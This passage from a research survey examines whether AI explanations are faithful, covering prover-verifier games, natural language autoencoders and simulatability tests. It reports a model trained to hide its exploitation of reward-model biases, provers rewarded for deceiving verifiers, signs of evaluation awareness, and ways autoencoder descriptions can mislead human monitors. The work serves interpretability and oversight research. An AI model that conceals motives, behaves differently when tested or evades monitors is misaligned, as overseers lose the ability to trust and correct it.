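This matters for language models because they learn to explain from human-written text, and people then rate their explanations. The participants who praised the wrong face did not intend to deceive, and their reasons would have satisfied most raters. Human explanations are therefore a poor standard of faithfulness, though still a reasonable standard of clarity.

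### Rewarding what a checker can verify

One response is to keep selecting explanations that people accept, but make it harder for bad ones to be accepted. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large language model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. In one role, the prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in the other, for convincing it with wrong ones. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution and gradually became harder to fool.

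People with little time to check also became more accurate at judging solutions from the honest role but less accurate at judging those from the deceptive role, so the game improved both the explanations and the deception. Training the prover only for correct answers had made its solutions harder for people to check.

If such a verifier accepts an explanation, that is good evidence that the answer is right, but much weaker evidence about how the model found it. The verifier would easily accept Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, because every step is correct and simple to check.

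Hase and Potts use a check that concerns the process more directly. They call it counterfactual simulation training, because a second model, the simulator, has to predict what the first would do if its input were different. For hints, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and writes a chain of thought.
2. The model answers the same question without the hint.
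3. The simulator sees the first question, the chain of thought and the first answer, and predicts the second answer.
4. If the prediction is right, training makes chains of thought like this one more likely. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the influence, and training uses the rewritten version if it leads the simulator to the right prediction.

The simulator predicts wrongly when the model hides a hint's influence or claims an influence the hint didn't have. The training penalises the model for writing reasoning that misleads the simulator about the hint, not for following the hint. That is an important difference from the Google run, where the training pressure appears to have favoured saying nothing. Mowshowitz's rule would forbid both kinds of training, since both train on the reasoning text.

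Hase and Potts score the result with the geometric mean of how often the simulator recognises a real influence and how often it correctly finds none. A model that always cited the hint would score zero, because the second rate would be zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. In one comparison, it raised the score by 27 points, against 5 for an earlier method that trains models to report their use of hints.

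The simulator's accuracy improved much less, by only 2 points, when a question was changed in a more general way, such as asking for the least instead of the most, although self-explanations can help with prediction even without such training. The new habit also did not extend to hints that argue against an option. The models seem to have learned to mention evidence that pushes them towards an answer, rather than everything that influences them.

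This check doesn't require anyone to judge whether the answer is good, so it also suits systems that are superhuman at a task. But the researchers knew to remove the hint only because they had put it there. To test a chess engine or a diagnostic system this way, someone would first have to suspect the factor that the explanation leaves out.

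## Can the internal state be rebuilt from the text?

Natural language autoencoders test an explanation against a whole activation, so researchers don't have to suspect a particular factor in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. The text scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

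### From numbers to words and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted code. Here the code is a short English text. For a single activation, the procedure has four steps:

1. The target system, a language model, reads some text. Researchers record its activation at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network, and rescale it to length 1. The result is *h*.
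2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with *h* in place of one of the words. It never sees the text that produced *h*. It writes a description, *z*, of four or five short passages.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z* and produces a list of numbers, *ĥ*.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The target system doesn't change.

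Training reduces the average squared error over many activations:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. Training adjusts the reconstructor directly to reduce this error. The verbalizer produces various descriptions, and training makes those that led to small errors more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

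FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers and took one of four equally common values: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each is at a squared distance of 1 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for (1, 0), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If the squared error is also 0.4 for two of the others and 0 for the last, *L* = 1.2/4 = 0.3 and the FVE is 0.7. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show which activations, or which numbers within them, the text failed to capture.

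### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target system, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. They therefore gave both copies a warm start by training them on activations paired with summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. To write each summary, Claude read a snippet of text and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it to predict what comes next. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

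In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style. A Kullback–Leibler penalty helps preserve that style by growing as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. Writing quality still declined steadily during training.

The researchers also checked whether the reconstructor relied on hidden signals in the wording. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time.

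### A rhyme, a language and a hidden motive

The main case studies involve ordinary tasks at which the models are not superhuman. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's real activation at the line break.

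With a strong enough push, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were muddled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the real activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Claude's rhyme did not change. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several positions, matter more at another layer, or be only partly preserved in the reconstruction.

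The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might simply have made Claude more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became more common, although the edit contained no instruction to give them. The setup is fragile, however, and the original behaviour did not reproduce on Claude's public interface.

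The method also helped find a fault in Claude's training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

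The auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Its training data included an invented Oxford paper listing 52 such biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to find the single motive behind the model's odd habits without seeing this data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it.

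The verbalizer in this test was a copy of the altered model, so its information about the invented paper may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. That hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it weakens the test as evidence about individual activations. The results also depended on the layer, since a version trained on a later layer named particular biases but not the motive behind them.

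### Identifying a state without describing it

In October, Šekrst and Geld argued that successful reconstruction can't confirm an explanation. Their argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of an internal state is faithful only if the state plays the role that the explanation gives it.
2. A text can identify a state while misdescribing its role or not mentioning it.
3. To rebuild a state, the reconstructor needs to know only which state it is.
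4. The score rewards a clause for bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not the clause is true.

So a high score doesn't show that the text is right about what the state does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to locate the state. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might barely change the score.

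The argument is less convincing where states with different roles also have different activations, because a false claim about the role would then lead the reconstructor to the wrong activation and lower the score. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" did move the rebuilt activation far enough to affect Claude's answers. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the score depends on the movement, not on whether the words are true.

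Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this reply in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If the verbalizer swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, the scores would stay the same but the descriptions would mislead every human reader. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that the words mean what people take them to mean.

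Training can also produce an autoencoder that rebuilds activations well from implausible text. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the summaries in the warm start with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. A normal autoencoder starts from much better summaries, but its reconstruction score can't show that those summaries were good.

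Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the fourth premise. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims about the input text and judge whether each was true. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the input increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. One related but false claim named a chronicle that the input, a passage about Korean historical records, never mentioned. The differences were noisy, so the error is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

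Šekrst and Geld take this as evidence that the score measures how close a claim is to the subject. They argue that if it measured truth, false claims near the subject would score no higher than other false claims. That seems right, but true claims still scored highest, so the score is weak evidence of truth for statements about the input. The experiment included no claims about what a state does, so it didn't test the main part of the objection.

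The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect it to fall, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do. They take the flat rate as a sign that training doesn't encourage confabulation. Šekrst and Geld take it as a sign that training doesn't discourage confabulation either, and both interpretations can be right.

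### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses and then check these in other ways, as they did with the faulty training data, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. They also recommend trusting general themes over specific details, and claims that recur at several positions over claims that appear once. In their comparisons with the input text, themes and recurring claims were more often true.

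In one of their cases, a user asked Claude to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on it, and a separate analysis of Claude's internal features supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the answer itself, not before. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

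Recurrence is limited evidence, because the same verbalizer writes every description and could repeat a mistake. To check for this, the language study also counted mentions of languages Claude did not switch to, and these mentions stayed near zero.

Šekrst and Geld accept this way of working for ordinary behaviour but point out that independent checks are missing where people most want to use the tool. Their main example is evaluation awareness, where a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of it on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the measure, and researchers could raise or lower it by changing Claude's activations directly.

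These results show that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same results, so the results don't establish that Claude believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims about a state's role separately and marking them as hypotheses. A researcher could edit such a claim and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does, the researcher can use the difference for an intervention; otherwise, the score is not evidence for the claim.

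### True claims and grounded claims

The verbalizer is a language model, so it can guess a likely detail that the activation doesn't contain and be right by luck. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) therefore separates whether a claim is true from whether it is grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depends on it. The test changes only that claim to a false alternative and runs both versions of the description through the reconstructor. If the change lowers the score by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded.

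Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims in descriptions generated by the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 percent of the claims were grounded (1.6 to 4.2 percent, depending on the threshold). This share is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Even if the test missed grounded claims just as often, the corrected share would be below 10 percent at the middle threshold.

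The score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the description. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist. Many of the details may therefore be missing from the activation, in which case any that the verbalizer reports would be guesses.

A false claim can also be grounded. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories with known facts. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. For example, the verbalizer might use "red" to stand for a silver mirror. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims stayed grounded.

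Anthropic's paraphrasing test could miss a code of this kind, because a paraphrase of "a red mirror" would still describe the mirror as red. Denamganaï looked for private conventions in two of the released autoencoders by using a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. This test showed signs of them in the Gemma-3-12B autoencoder but not in the Qwen2.5-7B one.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target system instead of the verbalizer. During the target's training, small added predictors keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of stated words that occurred in the text rose from 6 to 44 percent. A probe ranked a random true claim above a random false one 96 percent of the time,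 up from 82 percent.

RECAP requires developers to choose in advance which facts to keep readable and then retrain the model, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody has named. It also doesn't ensure that the model uses those facts. When Dingeto altered the activations that held them, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### Why the descriptions invent details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a description can be both useful and wrong. The input stated that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it gave were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Invented names like these may still help the reconstructor, because they indicate that a full name belongs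 at this point.

In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the input. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may be accurate. For example, if Claude plans to mention a rabbit that isn't in the input yet, a judge who checks only the input could mistake an accurate claim about the plan for an invention.

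Lek and colleagues also repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that the rate stayed flat for Claude. The studies used different models and judges, so they don't directly conflict, but neither found that better reconstruction makes the descriptions more truthful.

One cause may be that the standard score doesn't reward some kinds of partial information. Suppose a description correctly narrows the four activations from the earlier example down to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The reconstructor must still output a single guess of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 when it is right and 4 when it is wrong, which averages 2. With no description at all, the same guess has errors of 0, 2, 4 and 2 on the four activations, which also averages 2, so the true but incomplete description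 doesn't improve the score. A verbalizer that can narrow the activation down only this far would score just as well on average by naming one of the two at random, so the score gives it no incentive to express uncertainty.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and scores how well the reconstructor removes the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), a description that rules out (0, 1) now helps the reconstructor.

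| Model | Contradicted or unsupported claims, standard method | With Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the input, standard method | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions remained about as useful and had fewer writing defects, but most of their claims were still unsupported by the input. The new score also rewards predicting the activation rather than describing the text accurately.

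Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy more directly. After 500 rounds of normal training on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 rounds in which they also used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with only minor drawbacks. Applying the reward from the start worked less well, because the verbalizer became more accurate by becoming vague. For a notice about Korean classes that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer invented a connection with Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained for accuracy throughout wrote only "likely university setting".

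### Does the verbalizer only restate the input?

A verbalizer might score well by working out the input text from the activation and repeating it, which would tell readers little that they couldn't get from the text itself. Bazzani and Mossing found that this could account for much of a score. They trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the input, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The autoencoder they compared it with, which read 12 neighbouring activations at once, scored about 0.8. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11 consecutive tokens of the input, compared with about 3 for the ordinary version.

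Other experiments show that verbalizers can report things that are not in the input. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used copies of the same models, each of which had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. Every copy received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The verbalizer named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent, a difference that restating the prompts could not have produced.

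In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the activations for three words to make activations that no input had produced, as in "king − man + woman", where the expected result is "queen". Descriptions of the results named the expected word 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

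A reader of limited ability can also learn more from a description than from the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the questions, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Given only the text, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Qwen3-8B, so the text contained clues that Qwen3-8B could not report when asked.

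### Telling a true account from a false one

Naming a secret word identifies something in the activation, but oversight often requires choosing between similar accounts. Denamganaï tested this with conversations between users and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. A reader then ranked the accounts. A score of 0 matches the result with shuffled evidence, and 100 percent is a perfect ranking.

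Readers could often tell which conversation an explanation belonged to, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for Qwen. They were much worse at separating the true account from its close rivals. A language model reading the explanations gained 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it had the conversation itself. Šekrst and Geld draw this distinction too, but the claims here are about a conversation, which makes them easier to check than claims about a state's role.

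Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's own processing, that a hint in the prompt had caused its answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the same question without the hint showed whether the claim was true. A probe could find the hint's influence in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little about its influence from them. The descriptions therefore left out a cause that was present in the activation and easy to name.

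Bazzani and Mossing had similar trouble with Qwen3-8B. Their autoencoders stopped improving at revealing a hint's influence after 100 rounds of training, and changes such as reading 28 layers instead of one did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe supports another explanation, that the activations contain the information and the verbalizer omits it, but the two studies used different models and questions.

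More training can make descriptions less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, reconstruction kept improving after the first 100 rounds, but descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. Such details may add too little to the reconstruction score to be included in a short description.

### What the missing 20 to 40 percent means

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. That share doesn't measure the concept gap, because some of the missing information may be ordinary, such as an exact name that the verbalizer could not recover or had no room for. More training would also recover some of it, since the FVE was still rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps.

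The missing share also doesn't show how much the omissions matter. Suppose an activation had 100 numbers that varied independently and by equal amounts, and one of them decided whether the model answered a question. A description that conveyed the other 99 perfectly would have an FVE of 0.99 but omit the one that decided this. Another description could omit 40 of the numbers and still include everything that affected the answer.

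The explained 60 to 80 percent also doesn't show that people share the model's concepts. Zhang and Turner's autoencoder reached nearly the usual accuracy with statements that made no sense as descriptions of the input. An ordinary phrase can also identify a state even when people have no equivalent concept, just as the nearest chess term can identify an AlphaZero plan without explaining when to use it.

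Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. People might understand the trigger at once if someone showed it to them, so this wouldn't be a concept gap.

Researchers could look for a concept gap by replacing activations with their reconstructions and noting where the model's output changes. A change means the reconstruction has lost information that affects the output. If longer descriptions and more training repeatedly failed to recover that information, a missing concept would become a more plausible explanation. AlphaZero would be a good system to test, but the current method can't be applied to it directly because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target system, and AlphaZero can't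 produce text.

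## Does the explanation help predict what the system does?

AlphaZero can't put its activations into words, but a person or a language model can explain its moves, and anyone can check whether the explanation helps predict how it will play in other positions. This test of simulatability needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers call it counterfactual simulatability when the new input is a changed version of the one explained.

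The usual test has two phases:

1. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees an input, the system's answer and a changed input, and guesses how the system will answer the changed input.
2. The predictor guesses again, this time with the system's explanation of its first answer.

Researchers then run the system on the changed input and compare the accuracy of the two guesses. For example, a model might judge that a 65-year-old patient has heart disease and give age as the main reason. If the changed input describes a 35-year-old who is otherwise the same, someone who has read this explanation should expect a different answer.

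### The gain over guessing without it

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the value of an explanation as the share of the possible improvement that it delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A normalised gain of 1 means that every prediction was right with the explanations, 0 means that the explanations made no difference, and a negative score means that they misled the predictors. In the tests, predictors guessed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correctly 72.5 percent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 percent with them. The normalised gain is therefore 0.0955 / 0.275 ≈ 0.35, which means that the explanations reduced the predictors' mistakes by about 35 percent.

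Predictors can often guess right by assuming the answer will stay the same, or by answering the question themselves and expecting the model to agree. Without the first phase, a researcher might mistakenly credit the explanations with the whole 82 percent.

Dividing the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement makes models easier to compare. Explanations from Qwen 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5 both raised predictors' accuracy by about 7.4 percentage points, but Opus was easier to predict without them, so its normalised gain is 28 percent and Qwen's is 24. Dividing also magnifies noise when little room is left. If predictors are already right 98 percent of the time, one more point gained by chance counts as a normalised gain of 50 percent.

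### Patients, employees and traffic dilemmas

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on seven collections of records. Most of the questions were ordinary forecasts, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon resign, or whether a person earns more than $50,000. One collection contained traffic dilemmas about whom to save. To keep the changed inputs realistic, the researchers used other records from the same collection that differed from the original in at most two features. Five models made the predictions for 7,000 pairs of inputs.

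Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, usefulness showed no clear trend with model size.

These averages include some bad failures. The gain was 43 percent for diabetes but 6 percent for the traffic dilemmas, where the explanations of one Gemma model had a gain of −30 percent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues examined ten models for such failures and found that between 6 and 15 percent of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer.

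Some of the shortfall arises because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78 percent, compared with the measured gain of 36 percent.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more normalised gain, which the researchers take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. This advantage is consistent but small, as the unrelated model's explanations still produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain in each family of models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from things that any competent reader of the record could point out, such as which symptoms usually matter for heart disease.

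### Confident people, better-informed judges

Explanations have helped people predict a system's behavior much less than they have helped models predict it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They made follow-up questions in seven ways, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or changing "all" to "some". Explanations improved a weaker model judge's predictions by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15.

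Some of the weaker judge's gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer the answer. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 41 percent of the time without an explanation, which is worse than tossing a coin.

In the same study, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as models, but the clearest effect on people was an increase in confidence with little improvement in accuracy.

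The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also settled the follow-up question, but could mislead them when it included a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one participant read that mail carriers had been compared with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The model judge gave the same prediction as the people only about 60 percent of the time, so its larger gains are poor evidence of what people would learn.

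The form of the explanation matters too. A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-5 mini as the predictor. A chain of thought raised the share of exactly right predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, but an explanation that the model wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4. When a language model took an explanation that simply listed the most influential sentence and rewrote it into smoother prose, most of the benefit disappeared.

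Much of the useful information in a chain of thought was about the passage rather than the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore did not depend on which model produced the reasoning.

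### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

The results are less favourable for behaviour nobody expected. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for odd responses to real users' prompts. It then edits each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function that generated random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code used them as a multiplier and an offset. Gemma stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the misleading names had evidently caused the error.

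For each experiment, predictors answer whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved it by at most 15. The edits that made little difference are hard to rule out because the investigating model had selected each of them as promising enough to test.

Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did, and gave the explanations to five predictors ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The predictors did no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the two models to explain their behaviour in the style of CHIVE's reports. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. These explanations named specific edits very confidently, but often named the wrong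 ones. Strong predictors could follow them to the wrong conclusion, which reduced their accuracy because they already predicted well from the conversation.

Natural language autoencoders and two other tools for reading activations did not improve Claude Opus 4.8's predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But when the edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions stated that one caused the other only 0.6 percent of the time.

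Training models to answer only yes or no about the effect of an edit worked better. Both Qwen models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was from reading the same conversation. In a further experiment, a different model trained on the same examples predicted Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen3-8B predicted itself, so the experiment showed no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues had reported.

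### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A language model that predicts a system's behavior may barely use the explanation it is given. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied programs that classify texts, such as film reviews by sentiment or short biographies by occupation. Language models saw examples and explanations of how a program classified some texts, then predicted how it would classify others.

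The program had misclassified half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct class would score 50 percent. Predictors given only the class names scored above 70 percent on several collections. They must have shared at least 40 percent of the program's mistakes on those collections, presumably because the same texts confuse many models. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

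As a result, good and bad explanations could get the same score. Two methods explained a program that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons. One described the program's concept for dentists with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while the other used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Predictors scored 71.2 percent with either method.

An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, so that predictors had to learn from the explanations what "Class_0" meant. Poché and colleagues show that this rewards explanations for revealing the hidden name, even if they don't show how the program recognises the class. They made up explanations that only revealed the name, for example by linking Class_0 to the word "surgeon", and these beat every genuine explanation method.

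The two problems distort the measured gain in opposite directions. If the predictor can already solve the task by itself, an explanation can add little, so a useful one can appear worthless. An explanation that leaks the hidden names produces a large gain without explaining anything. Poché and colleagues tested only predictors that had at most 15 billion weights and did not reason before answering, so stronger predictors may make better use of explanations.

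### What could reconcile the results

Predictor strength explains some of the disagreement. The results of Mayne and colleagues already show that stronger predictors have less to gain, even after the adjustment for room to improve:

| Predictor | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
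| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

But strength can't fully explain the difference. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, untrained explanations didn't help even Gemma-3-12B, which is smaller than the Gemma model in the table. The model giving the explanations isn't the main difference either, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had a normalised gain of 29 percent on the records and none on the unexpected behaviours, although it reasoned before answering in the first study but not the second.

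The tasks are the most likely reason, as Karvonen and colleagues also suggest. A patient record has a handful of features, and the changed record alters one or two, so an explanation that lists the important features will usually cover whatever changed. A real conversation can contain hundreds of details that might matter, and an explanation that names three of them often won't help predict what happens when a different one changes. CHIVE also selects behaviour that a capable model finds surprising, and a sensible-sounding explanation is least likely to be right about such behaviour.

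The studies also differ in how closely the explained case resembles the one being predicted. Mayne and colleagues gave predictors an explanation of a nearly identical case, while predictors in the study by Poché and colleagues had to apply what they learned from some texts to entirely different ones.

Training by Hase and Potts fits this pattern, since it helped far more with planted hints than with more general changes. They kept only general questions where the predictor and the model disagreed about the correct answer. A predictor that relied on its own opinion would mispredict the model's answer, so it had to use the model's reasoning.

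These studies therefore support the claim that a model's explanation can help a moderately capable predictor when the inputs vary in a few familiar ways. The evidence is much weaker for surprising behaviour and for human readers.

### Predicting a neuron from its label

Researchers first used prediction on a large scale to test explanations of single neurons. A neuron is one unit of a network, and its activation is a single number for each word or piece of a word in the input. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of the older model GPT-2. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the method in three steps:

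1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts in which the neuron was highly active, with its activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a label such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 sees only the label and predicts the neuron's activation for each word of other excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *â* and the real ones *a*:

*r* = covariance(*a*, *â*) / (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *â*).

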